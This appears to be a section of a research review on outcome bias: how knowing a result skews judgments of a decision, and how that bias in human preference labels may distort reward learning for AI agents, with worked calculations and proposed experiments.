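An extension of the dice game could test whether principals use results only to infer what the agent bought. The same principals would see the roll in every round but the agent's purchase in only half of them, and would guess the purchase for money in the rest. If they use results only for inference, a win should shift their fines by about 1.1 numbers when the purchase is hidden and not at all when it is visible. If the shift is the same in both conditions, seeing the agent's choice does nothing to correct the judgment. The paid guesses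 would show whether principals who overreact to a loss believe that the agent bought less. Brownback (2025), in *Outcome bias*, has registered a related experiment that varies how the game presents chance and measures whether an agent's luck affects what people think of the agent in unrelated matters.

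## Why outcomes enter the rating and what reduces their effect

Principals in the dice game knew the odds and what the agent had bought, but the roll still changed the fines they imposed. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which point to different remedies. Baron and Hershey start by suggesting that a bad result can lower a rating either directly or through hindsight bias, which makes the risk seem greater in retrospect.

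### When a bad result makes the risk look larger

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), a classic study of hindsight bias, Fischhoff gave students short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a sentence reporting one of four possible endings as the true one. All the students estimated how probable each ending had been.

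Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in all of them students gave an ending a higher probability when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff acknowledges that this isn't always a mistake, because readers may learn something about similar wars from how one of them ended. But in a second experiment, students who were told to answer as if they didn't know the ending overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

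FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication of this work (890 people, *d* = 0.60) and two failed ones.

Kneer and Skoczeń traced the effect from judgments of probability to judgments of blame in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She doesn't expect a flood this year, so she spends the flood protection money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

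People who read about the flood thought it had been more probable (*d* = 0.66) and blamed the farmer more (*d* = 0.70). Their answers fit a chain of beliefs that she had less reason to expect a dry year, so she should have known about the danger, and so she deserved more blame. When Kneer and Skoczeń controlled for the first two beliefs, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame, but about two-thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

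Nobody had told these readers how likely a flood was, so part of the change may be reasonable inference. Nobes et al. (2023) also found that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, but left open whether the cause is hindsight bias or reasonable updating. Kneer and Skoczeń call the change a bias because most people who saw both versions together gave the two farmers nearly the same probability of a flood. But careful reasoners would do that too. After seeing one farm flood, they could reasonably conclude that such rivers flood more often than they had thought, but they should still give two identical farms the same risk when they see one flooded and one dry.

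Stating the odds avoids this difficulty. In another experiment, participants also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. Whether the flood happened then had no significant effect on how probable they thought it had been (*d* = 0.10) or how negligent they thought the farmer was, but they still blamed her more if it happened. More than half rated the chance above 5%, but the average rating was about the same whether or not the flood happened, so these higher ratings can't explain much of the remaining difference in blame.

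Hindsight therefore explains only part of the effect. The 1988 students were given the odds from the start, and even with this remedy their ratings still differed with the outcome.

Both routes can also operate at the same time outside the laboratory. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, surveyed people in Britain and Germany about two weeks after the 2012 Games and analyzed 282 responses. People who thought the Games had gone well rated the 2005 decision to award them to London more highly, with a correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. People who thought a success had been foreseeable also rated the decision more highly, but foreseeability explained almost none of the link between the Games' perceived success and the decision's rating. The survey can't show what caused what, since someone who is fond of London may approve of both the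 Games and the decision.

### What the result brings to mind

A reader who knows that a patient died in surgery will find it hard to stop thinking about the risk of death, and may give that risk too much weight even when trying to judge the decision afresh. Fischhoff noticed something similar with the passage about the war, which mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11.

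Baron and Hershey tested this explanation in their second and third experiments. After rating each decision, students rated arguments for and against it from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 30 (decisive). One argument for surgery was that it might succeed, and one against was that it might kill the patient. The researchers added the ratings of the arguments for the decision and subtracted the ratings of those against it. If a good result draws attention to the supporting arguments, this score should be higher after a success.

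| What the students judged | Gap in ratings of the decision | Did the arguments' importance change with the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A physician's decision to operate | 4.97 | Yes |
| A patient's decision to have the operation | 4.15 | Not significantly |
| Whether to order an X-ray for cancer | 3.50 | Not significantly |
| A gamble that the man took | 9.91 | Yes |
| A gamble that the man turned down | 5.03 | Not significantly |

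The outcome affected ratings of the decision in all five sets of cases, but it clearly affected how important students rated the arguments in only two. Baron and Hershey couldn't explain why the importance ratings shifted when a physician chose an operation but not when a patient chose the same one. They could have missed a small shift, since each experiment had about 40 students. The two positive findings are also open to doubt, because the students rated the arguments after rating the decision and may have been justifying that rating.

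This explanation can apply even when people know the odds, since knowing that a risk is 8% doesn't determine how much attention to give it. The obvious remedy is to make the outcome that didn't happen as vivid as the one that did.

### Rules, lucky people and what others would do

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people learn to judge decisions by their results where this is sensible, then keep doing it where it isn't. People may learn this from seeing others punished when reasonable choices turned out badly. Under this explanation, stating the odds wouldn't help much, because someone who follows a rule rigidly doesn't check whether it applies.

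If people do follow such a rule, they seldom mention it. Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings in their own words, and only 116 of the 705 who finished the survey, about 16%, gave the outcome as a reason. In the 1988 card experiment, some students' trust in the classmate changed with the result, but only one of them cited the result when explaining their opinion of the classmate as a decision maker. The roulette gambles also fit this explanation poorly. A habit learned from informative results should be weaker when a wheel determines the outcome, but the gap was larger for roulette than for surgery. No experiment described here tests the rule directly. Researchers could test it by giving some people practice at a task where results reveal skill and others practice at a game of chance, then asking both groups to rate the same decisions.

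People may also think some individuals are lucky by nature. Baron and Hershey connect this idea with Ellen Langer's 1975 finding that people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked its number themselves. Someone who believes in lucky people can accept the stated odds and still prefer a physician whose patients survive.

The card experiment offers only limited support for the idea that people see luck as a talent. When asked to rate the classmate as a decision maker, 88 of the 111 students answered "average." After two wins, 6 students rated the classmate above average and 4 below. After two losses, 2 rated the classmate above average and 11 below. If students saw luck as a talent, we would expect more of them to rate the classmate above average after two wins. Showing people a longer record should weaken this belief, because lucky runs rarely last.

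Aiyer and colleagues looked at social norms. They asked whether most people in the same situation would go ahead with the operation, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Answers averaged 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. Among people who had read the same result, each extra point on this question went with a rating of the decision that was 0.66 points higher. The part of the outcome effect that could run through norms is therefore about

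$$0.25 \times 0.66 \approx 0.17 \text{ points, out of a total of } 1.10, \text{ or about } 15\%$$

where 0.25 is the effect of success on the norms question. The same analysis gave almost nothing for how responsible the decision maker seemed or for whether people thought outcomes should count.

Aiyer and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and call it "fairly weak evidence." The question about norms always came after the rating, so people who had just criticized the physician may have assumed that others would disagree with the physician. The question was also about whether others would choose the operation, not whether they judge decisions by their results. If norms do matter, one remedy would be to tell judges how many experienced physicians would have operated, using answers the physicians gave before anyone knew the result.

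Some of the effect may come from how people use the word "decision." Blank and colleagues point out that it is natural to call ordering the fish "a good decision" if the fish was delicious, which treats the outcome as part of the decision. In their Olympics survey, answers to three questions about how the committee had decided tended to correlate with one another, but answers about whether it was a good decision overall were less closely related to them. The 2023 replication asked people to evaluate the physician's decision, so some may have been rating the decision and its outcome together. But Baron and Hershey asked specifically about "the quality of thinking" and still found an effect.

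### Testing the remedies

Kneer and Skoczeń used the story of the strawberry farmer to test several ways of reducing the outcome's effect. The table gives *d* for the difference between people's judgments when the flood happened and when it didn't.

| What people read or did | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the chance of a flood, then read one ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
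| Read both possible endings, then learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read one ending and the expert's figure of 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Compared two farmers, one with each ending | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because they come from different groups of people. The group that read both possible endings had its own comparison group, in which the values were 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled these results with those from a second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, every method in the table except estimating the chance beforehand clearly reduced the effect on blame. In the driving story, the *d* for blame was higher with that estimate (0.68) than without it (0.52).

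Having people read about both endings works without anyone needing to know the odds. Its effect fits the explanation based on attention, but it also reduced the difference in how probable people thought the harm had been, so the experiment can't show whether it worked by changing what people thought about or by reducing hindsight bias.

Judging early may still help, despite the weak result for early estimates. The people who made those estimates judged only the chance of harm, and they could change their minds after reading the ending. Someone who commits to a rating of the decision itself before learning the result may find it harder to change it afterward, just as many of the 1988 students stuck to their first rating of a case.

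Savani and King (2015), in *Perceiving outcomes as determined by external forces*, start from the idea that people underestimate how much outside factors contribute to a decision maker's results. In three experiments, they found less outcome bias among people who thought of a person's interactions with the world as events instead of actions or choices. In the driving game, for example, we could say "the tunnel sent the vehicle to the far exit" instead of "the vehicle took the tunnel and came out at the far exit."

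With this approach, people who stop thinking about choices may pay less attention to how good a choice was, as well as to luck. Their ratings would then show less outcome bias without measuring decision quality any better. A fair test would vary both the choice and the result, and check whether people still rate good choices above bad ones.

Warnings seem to do little. Kneer and Skoczeń cite a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell in which explaining hindsight bias to people failed to reduce it. In Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiments, a reminder to evaluate the decision itself didn't remove outcome bias. They recommend reviewing a failed decision from the decision maker's point of view at the time, which gives the judge something specific to do, but they didn't test this.

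Experience may reduce outcome bias somewhat. Aiyer and colleagues mention one study in which the bias was weaker among more senior people, and another in which it was stronger when people's professional identity was prominent. But experienced coaches still dropped players after narrow defeats, perhaps partly to satisfy owners and fans. Brownback and Kuhn concluded that bringing in a neutral judge was ineffective against the bias in the dice game, as was letting principals decide whether to see the roll.

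### Seeing two cases side by side

Labelers always compare two segments, so it matters whether comparison reduces or increases outcome bias. Comparison may reduce it because people can see when two choices were the same. People who see only the case that ended badly may take the result as a sign of carelessness, but if they see both cases, they can see that the lucky person was just as careless.

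The comparison of the two farmers supports this. More than 60% of people blamed them equally, and in the driving story 86% blamed the two drivers equally. Kneer and Machery had earlier found the same pattern in *No luck for moral luck*. A minority still blamed the unlucky person more, so the table shows a moderate effect even for side-by-side judgments.

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (*Overcoming the outcome bias*, 2016) expected a similar benefit but found the opposite. Their participants judged someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good result, or both people together. Those who judged both gave more weight to the results, and paid less attention to intentions when rewarding or punishing them and when judging how valuable it would be to deal with each person again. In another of the five experiments, people recommended how to divide funds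 between investment managers, and also showed more outcome bias when they judged the managers together.

One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other work. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who collected the data for their joint papers, the other three authors state that she was not involved in collecting data for any of these experiments.

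The two sets of findings are compatible because the comparisons were different. The two farmers had made the same choice and differed only in their results. In the experiments by Sezer and colleagues, the person with better intentions always had the worse result. Results are usually easier to compare than people's reasons. Sezer and colleagues conclude that judging two people together made it harder to attend to their intentions. In their last experiment, emphasizing intentions before participants learned the results helped those who judged both people together.

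A labeler who sees two vehicles leave the same fork and enter the same tunnel is in a position like that of someone comparing the two farmers. It should be fairly easy to notice that the choices were identical and mark a tie. But even then, a minority who favor the lucky vehicle can affect the training data, because few people lean the other way. When the 1988 students rated the same gamble with different results, they gave the winning version a higher rating in 60.0% of pairs, a lower one in 11.9% and an equal one in 28.1%. If labelers answered in the same proportions and marked ties for equal ratings, the average label for the winning version would be

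$$0.600 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.281 \approx 0.74$$

Labelers who ignored luck would average 0.5. The students judged the two versions some distance apart in a list, so the figure may be lower for real side-by-side comparisons.

Most pairs of segments differ in both the choices and the results, as in the experiments by Sezer and colleagues. For those pairs, the evidence suggests that comparison makes the results more prominent. The evidence is indirect, because fair or selfish intentions are not the same as good or bad choices under uncertainty, although the experiment with investment managers comes closer to testing such choices. Even a tiny difference between two equally good choices can make it hard to see that they were equally good. If two robots grip a glass at slightly different angles and only one drops it, the labeler can't be sure that the angle didn't matter, and the broken glass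 is by far the easiest difference to see.

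## Whether labelers comparing segments judge outcomes or decisions

The driving game is better than two robots gripping a glass for testing what labelers are judging, because researchers can calculate the value of every square on the map. So they can work out which of two segments contains the better choices and which one ended better.

### What the 2022 labels show

Knox and colleagues used a driving game to compare the regret model with the partial return model. The map was a 10-by-10 grid with coins, a destination, roadblocks, sheep, and stretches of brick road that carried an extra penalty. A player who hit a sheep lost 50 points, and the trip ended. They designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would often struggle to find the best move.

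Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people, then dropped 58 who scored too low on a test of how the game worked and 35 who at least once preferred a segment in which the vehicle hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 provided 1,812 labels, mostly for segments of three moves.

The table compares how well the models predicted labels held out from fitting. The loss is the average penalty per label, so lower is better. The last column gives the probability that a model would have to assign to every recorded choice to have the same loss.

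| Preference model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for the first state, partial return and last state | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the labels better than the partial return did, though neither predicted them very well. Allowing for a constant chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models.

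The partial return did worse because people cared where the vehicle ended up. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, labels still correlated (at 0.3 or more) with how much the value of the vehicle's position had changed. In the model with separate weights, the best fit gave the last state 0.94 times the weight of the partial return, and the first state −0.53 times. People counted the last state almost in full but corrected only about half for a good or bad start. Their labels fall about midway between the change in expected return, which corrects for the start completely, and the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy, which ignores it.

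None of this can reveal outcome bias, and neither could more labels from the same map, because every move on it had only one possible result. When there is no luck, regret and the change in expected return match.

Some later work treats the question as settled. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often prefer a decision that earned less if it would have turned out well under plausible alternatives. It cites psychological research on how people compare what happened with what might have happened. But such comparisons can also produce outcome bias. The students who judged roulette gambles rated a man lower for turning down a gamble when they learned it would have won.

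Kim and colleagues built a training method on their argument, and it improved language models' results on mathematical problems. This doesn't show how people treat luck either, because each new step of a model's reasoning is added to the text so far, and chance plays no part in which state the step leads to.

### Adding tunnels to the game

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested people in the game with random tunnels, and the current version of their paper, first posted in 2025, includes the results. On the map they used, entering either of the two leftmost tunnels was the best move, because the vehicle was far from the destination. Entering either of the two rightmost tunnels was a mistake.

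Three groups of 10 people labeled the same set of about 500 pairs, 50 per person. Both segments in a pair started on the same square, and in most pairs each segment was three random moves. One group answered the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" The other two answered questions meant to direct them toward decisions or toward expected outcomes.

In the table, accuracy is how often people chose the segment that scored better under the model their question was meant to encourage.

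| Question | Intended model | Accuracy with the neutral question | Accuracy with this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |

Neither question had a significant effect in the intended direction. The loss under the intended model fell slightly in both groups, but chance alone would produce differences this large 41% of the time for the question about decision-making and 88% of the time for the other question. For the question about decision-making, accuracy moved the wrong way even though the loss fell, which can happen because the loss also depends on how confident the model was in each prediction.

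Only one result was significant. The question about which path people would prefer to start with was meant to draw attention to expected outcomes, but its labels fit the regret model better than the neutral question's labels did. The main text gives *p* < 0.05 for this shift, and an appendix gives *p* < 0.01.

The appendix also plots each group's loss under both models. Each new question produced labels that fit both models better than the neutral question's labels did. The models agree about any pair in which nobody enters a tunnel, so a question that makes people answer more consistently will improve the fit of both. These results therefore don't show that asking about outcomes makes people judge decisions.

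The test statistics support the same conclusion. The test compares two groups' labels pair by pair and ignores pairs where the model predicts both labels equally well. For the change in expected return, the printed figures imply that about 120 pairs counted. For regret, the statistic is too large to have come from fewer than 231 pairs, although the labels were the same. This is probably because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted the reward scale to each group separately, so the loss could differ even where two people gave the same label. Part of the shift may therefore reflect greater consistency rather than a change in which segments people chose.

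The group that answered the neutral question best shows what people do without prompting. The change in expected return fit its labels slightly better than regret did, with an accuracy of 67.8% against 65.9%. We would expect this if people gave some weight to luck, but the difference is only nine or ten labels out of 500. If the two models favored different segments in 50 pairs, people would have agreed with the change in expected return in about 30 of them and with regret in about 20. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The labels also came from only 10 people, so one or two with unusual habits could account for the difference.

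Luck can have affected few of the labels. The paper doesn't report how many segments included a trip through a tunnel. On a map of 100 squares with four tunnels, a random move would enter a tunnel about 4% of the time, and about 22% of pairs would include at least one trip. Even in those pairs, the segment with the better choices would often have ended better too.

The screening method may also have mattered. As in 2022, the researchers removed anyone who preferred a segment that ended with the vehicle hitting a sheep to one that didn't. In an example elsewhere in the paper, one of the tunnel exits has a sheep on it. If the labeling map had such an exit, this rule would have removed people who preferred a sensible choice with an unlucky result, as someone judging decisions should.

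### Stronger ways to influence labels

Changing a question is easy but has a weak effect. In versions of the game without chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried showing people the scores and training people to calculate them. The table again gives the accuracy of the intended model, with and without the attempt to influence people.

| Method | People influenced / comparison group | Intended model | Without influence | With influence |
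|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the score | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch games | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train people, then switch games | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
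| Change the question | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying a score had a large effect even though nobody told people to use it. But a program can display the score only if it can already compute the reward, which the labels are supposed to reveal. Training people avoids this problem because they can learn a way of judging in one game and apply it in another.

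To test this, the researchers trained people in the driving game and then had them label segments of a game about a spaceship trying to reach Earth. Training in the partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret had no effect on how well the labels fit the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. People trained in regret found it harder to focus (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.2 for those trained in the partial return) and rated themselves worse at working out the score (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is close to "very easy," so fatigue may not explain everything. The untrained group's labels already fit regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

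The regret training has a more serious problem with luck. The researchers taught people to add the score so far to the most the vehicle could still earn, and to choose the path with the higher total. When chance plays no part, this gives the same ranking as regret and is easier to calculate. With tunnels, the total includes the full effect of luck. At the fork, it is 45 for a vehicle that comes out at the near exit and 25 for one that comes out at the far exit, so a well-trained labeler would always pick the lucky vehicle. To judge the decision, people would have to average over all the exits.

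Other projects can also instruct labelers to judge results. For *S-EPOA* (2024), the researchers themselves labeled clips of simulated robots. When comparing two clips of a running cheetah, they were instructed to choose the one where it ran faster, or where it traveled farther if the speeds were similar. If the cheetah in one clip fell behind through bad luck, a labeler following these instructions would be right to choose the other clip.

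### A test with identical choices

None of these experiments isolates the effect of luck, because the segments people compared usually differed in the agent's choices as well. A better test would use pairs of segments that have the same start and actions and differ only in the chance result. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented to show the calculation.

*Lessons from Luck* (2026) applied the same principle to language models. Models wrote lessons from the results of using a tool, and the experimenters varied the result by chance while keeping the decision and the available information fixed. After the better tool had failed by bad luck, models that read a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of later runs, compared with 0.4% for models that saw the same failure with an irrelevant note instead. The study shows that an experiment can separate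 a lucky result from a good choice, though it provides no direct evidence about human labelers.

Human labelers would compare two clips of a vehicle entering the same tunnel at the same fork. In one clip the vehicle would come out 4 moves from the destination, and in the other it would come out 24 moves away. Both clips should stop at the tunnel exit, because the same next move could be right at one exit and wrong at the other. Labelers would first have to pass a quiz showing they know the exits are random and equally likely. They would then say which path reflects better decision-making, with the lucky vehicle on the left half of the time.

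Both vehicles have a regret of zero, so the regret model predicts that each will get 50% of the choices. Suppose 80 people each compare one pair, and 56 of them, or 70%, choose the lucky vehicle. If people were really choosing evenly, the standard error of the percentage, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{80}} \approx 0.056$$

The result is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.056 ≈ 3.6 standard errors from an even split. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand experiments. Eighty labels from 10 people would be much weaker evidence than one label from each of 80 people.

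Converting this result into *w*, the weight on luck, requires one more quantity. Some people choose the higher-scoring segment almost every time, while others choose more erratically. Let *k* measure how strongly a one-point difference in score affects their choices. The two vehicles differ by 20 points of luck, so

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-20kw}} = 0.70, \qquad kw = \frac{\ln(0.70/0.30)}{20} \approx 0.042$$

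The test reveals only the product of *k* and *w*. The same 70% could come from consistent labelers who give luck little weight or from erratic ones who give it a lot:

| *k*, the effect of one point on choices | *w*, the weight on luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 0.042 | 1 |

Researchers therefore need to estimate *k* separately, from the same people's choices between segments that involve no chance. If these people choose the better segment 73% of the time when it is better by three points, *k* is ln(0.73/0.27) / 3, or about 0.33, and *w* is about 0.13. This value of *k* is realistic, since the weights Knox and colleagues fitted to their labels were 0.34 per point of partial return and 0.32 per point of the last state's value.

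A *w* of 0.13 means that labelers discount luck by 87%, but this is still slightly more than the one-ninth weight needed to favor the bad bet that paid off in the earlier example. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 80 choices. The true percentage of choices favoring the lucky vehicle could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 80%, which gives a *w* between 0.06 and 0.21 even if we know *k* exactly. If labelers gave luck the weight of 0.31 estimated for the principals in the dice game, about 89% of them would choose the lucky vehicle.

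Some people might see that the decisions were equally good and choose the lucky vehicle only because they had to choose something. Letting them mark a tie, counted as half a choice for each vehicle, would reduce this problem. Researchers could also vary the distance between the exits. If people give luck a fixed weight, the results above imply that 54% would choose the lucky vehicle when the exits differ by 4 points and 84% when they differ by 40. If they use luck only to break ties, the percentage should stay about the same.

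The wording of the question also matters, because people can reasonably prefer the lucky vehicle's position. Asking half the people which path they prefer, and the other half which path reflects better decision-making, would show how much of the effect comes from simply liking good results.

### Giving too much weight to the last moment

People might also choose the lucky vehicle because its good position is the last thing they see. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of how people label their own emotions, describes the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Clips in the tunnel test end with the chance result, so a labeler who gives extra weight to the end would seem to give extra weight to luck.

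*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that people who watch clips of an agent may give more weight to the later and more intense parts. Its experiments showed short clips side by side so that neither had the advantage of coming second, but the end of each clip could still carry extra weight. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses a related idea in training. It assumes that a robot's behavior seems best at some peak and then seems to get worse until a person steps in.

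Little direct evidence shows that the peak-end rule affects labels on clips of a second or two. In an experiment reported in *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), people watched a video about robots and said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to one of them. They offered 512 yen on average when the video's peak and end were positive, and 409 yen when both were negative. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.039), and the experiment measured generosity toward a robot rather than judgments of its decisions.

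A striking moment can also deserve extra weight. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes two clips of a simulated four-legged robot. In one, the robot got closer to its goal but flipped over. A simple distance-based formula scored that clip higher, but the human labeler chose the other. The labeler was probably right, since a robot on its back is unlikely to get much farther.

To help separate luck from timing, researchers could add to the tunnel test a comparison of two vehicles that start and finish on the same squares and collect the same number of coins, but at different times. With no chance involved, the two segments have the same regret, so a preference for the vehicle that collects its coins later would show that people give extra weight to the end.

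Researchers could also move the luck to the beginning of each clip. Each vehicle would open a box that contains either nothing or 20 points, with equal probability, and both would then drive the same route to the same square. The last frames would look alike, so a preference for the lucky vehicle couldn't come from how the clips ended. A large prize might still stand out as a peak. To allow for this, researchers could estimate *k* from pairs in which one vehicle earns a similar prize at the same point by choosing better. Any extra attention to the prize would then affect both sets of pairs and largely cancel out of *w*.

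## Whether luck in the labels averages out in training

Even if labelers give luck some weight, training on many labels might cancel its effect. A large dataset contains both lucky and unlucky trips through the tunnel, and the luck of an action averages to zero over many repetitions. Whether the effect cancels depends on what the program scores and on how much can be inferred from the labels about the size of each gain or loss.

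### When planning does the averaging

Suppose labelers at the fork judge only by results, and the program learns a separate score for each result of the first move. By change in expected return, coming out at the near exit scores +10, coming out at the far exit −10, and taking the road −5.

The agent can choose the tunnel or the road but not the exit, so it has to average the two tunnel scores. If it knows that the exits are equally likely, it gets 0 for the tunnel and −5 for the road, and correctly takes the tunnel. The labels reflected luck, but the agent used them only to learn the value of each exit and accounted for the odds itself.

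The same is true if labelers give luck only part of its weight. The score for a step is then minus the regret plus *w* times the luck, and the luck averages zero, so

$$\text{average score of an action} = -\text{regret} + w \times 0 = -\text{regret}$$

An agent that averages correctly therefore ranks actions by regret whether *w* is 0, 0.31 or 1. This is the best case for labels about outcomes, which are also easier for people to provide than labels about decisions.

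The agent needs to know the odds of coming out at each exit, or to learn them from experience. It also needs scores that reflect how much better or worse each exit is than the road. If the labels show only that the near exit is better and the far exit is worse, the agent can't tell whether the tunnel is worth the risk.

### Labels that reveal only an order

Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that even unlimited labels can leave open whether an agent should take a risk. In their example, a safe action always gives 0 points, while a risky action gives either a prize or −10 points with equal probability. The risky action averages −0.5 points if the prize is 9, so the agent should play safe, but +0.5 if the prize is 11, so the agent should take the risk.

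If labelers always choose the segment with the higher reward, they will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A program can therefore set the prize at 9 when it is really 11 and still fit every label, but the agent it trains will make the wrong choice.

Knox and colleagues relate this to the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An *ordinal* utility function gives only the order of the outcomes, but choosing between gambles requires a *cardinal* one, which also captures how far apart the outcomes are. Labels based on regret avoid the problem because each label is already a comparison between gambles. Labelers who judge by regret would prefer the risky segment even if it lost when the prize is 11, and the safe segment even if the risky one won when the prize is 9.

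Real labelers are less consistent, which can make the size of a prize easier to estimate, as long as the logistic rule describes their errors correctly. Under that rule, careful labelers would choose the safe segment over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9 and once in 60,000 if it were 11. If each point had only a tenth as much effect on their choices, they would choose the win 71% of the time for a prize of 9 and 75% for a prize of 11, and about 2,000 comparisons would be enough to tell the two apart.

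Longer segments can also reveal the relative sizes of gains and losses. If labelers prefer a clip with three small gains and one loss to a clip in which nothing happens, the gains together must outweigh the loss. This may partly explain why, in Knox and colleagues' simulations without chance, longer segments tended to produce better agents when simulated labelers consistently chose the higher partial return.

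Knox and colleagues also ran simulations with random outcomes. Each environment was a grid of 25 squares with one safe finishing square worth 50 points and between one and seven risky ones. A risky square gave a win or a loss with equal probability, and every other move lost a point. Each setting had 10 environments, with 3,000 labeled pairs of three-move segments in each. The simulated labelers judged by either regret or partial return, and their choices were either perfectly consistent or varied randomly according to the logistic rule. The program always used the correct preference model.

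The table shows in how many of the 10 environments the agent learned to act almost as well as possible.

| Win | Loss | Average of a risky square | Regret labels, consistent or erratic | Consistent partial-return labels | Erratic partial-return labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

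In the first setting, the safe square is better than even a win, so knowing the order of the results is enough to choose correctly. In the third, a risky square is worth almost exactly as much as the safe one on average, so confusing them makes little difference. The second and fourth settings are better tests because a win beats the safe square and a loss is worse than an ordinary move in both, but the agent should seek out the risky squares in one and avoid them in the other. The agent can't distinguish these two settings from consistent labels about rewards, and it failed in both.

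Erratic labels fixed the problem in the fourth setting but not in the second, and Knox and colleagues don't explain why. The errors can't have provided much information about the largest gains and losses, because the logistic rule almost never produces an error when two segments differ by 50 points or more. The perfect results for regret also come from simulated labelers who knew the exact value of every action, which people may not know.

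### One score for each action

Luck does more damage if the program scores only the action and ignores its result. Suppose a risky action gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points the other 10%, while a safe action always gives 0. The risky action is worse on average:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -1.1$$

Labelers who judge by results under the logistic rule will choose the risky segment 73% of the time when it wins and almost never when it loses. Overall, they choose it in

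$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{20}} \approx 66\%$$

of comparisons. To fit this percentage, the program has to score the risky action ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.65 points, above the safe one, when it is really 1.1 points worse. More labels don't help. With 10,000 of them, the standard error of the 66% is only half a percentage point, so the program would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

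Luck averages out to zero in points, but labels don't record points. If the chance of being chosen starts at 50%, winning 1 point raises it to 73%, while losing 20 points can only lower it to 0%. The loss is 20 times as large as the win but has only about twice the effect on the labels, and wins are nine times as common.

The size of the error depends on how consistent labelers are. As in the tunnel test, *k* is the effect of one point on their choices.

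| *k* | Choose the risky segment if it won | Choose it if it lost | Choose it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 12% | 48% |
| 0.33 | 58% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | almost 0% | 66% |
| Perfectly consistent | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With very erratic labelers, the risky action comes out slightly behind, as it should, because small differences in score change the probability of a choice roughly in proportion, so gains and losses nearly cancel. At 0.33, the value suggested by the human labels from the 2022 driving game, a small majority favors the risky action. Making labelers more consistent without changing what they judge makes this error worse.

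These figures assume that labelers judge only by results. With *k* = 1, they would choose the risky action more than half the time only if they gave luck a weight above about 0.63. At 0.31, the weight estimated for principals in the dice game, they would choose it in 35% of comparisons, compared with 25% if they ignored luck. The program would then rank the actions correctly but underestimate how much worse the risky one is, putting the difference at about 0.6 points instead of 1.1.

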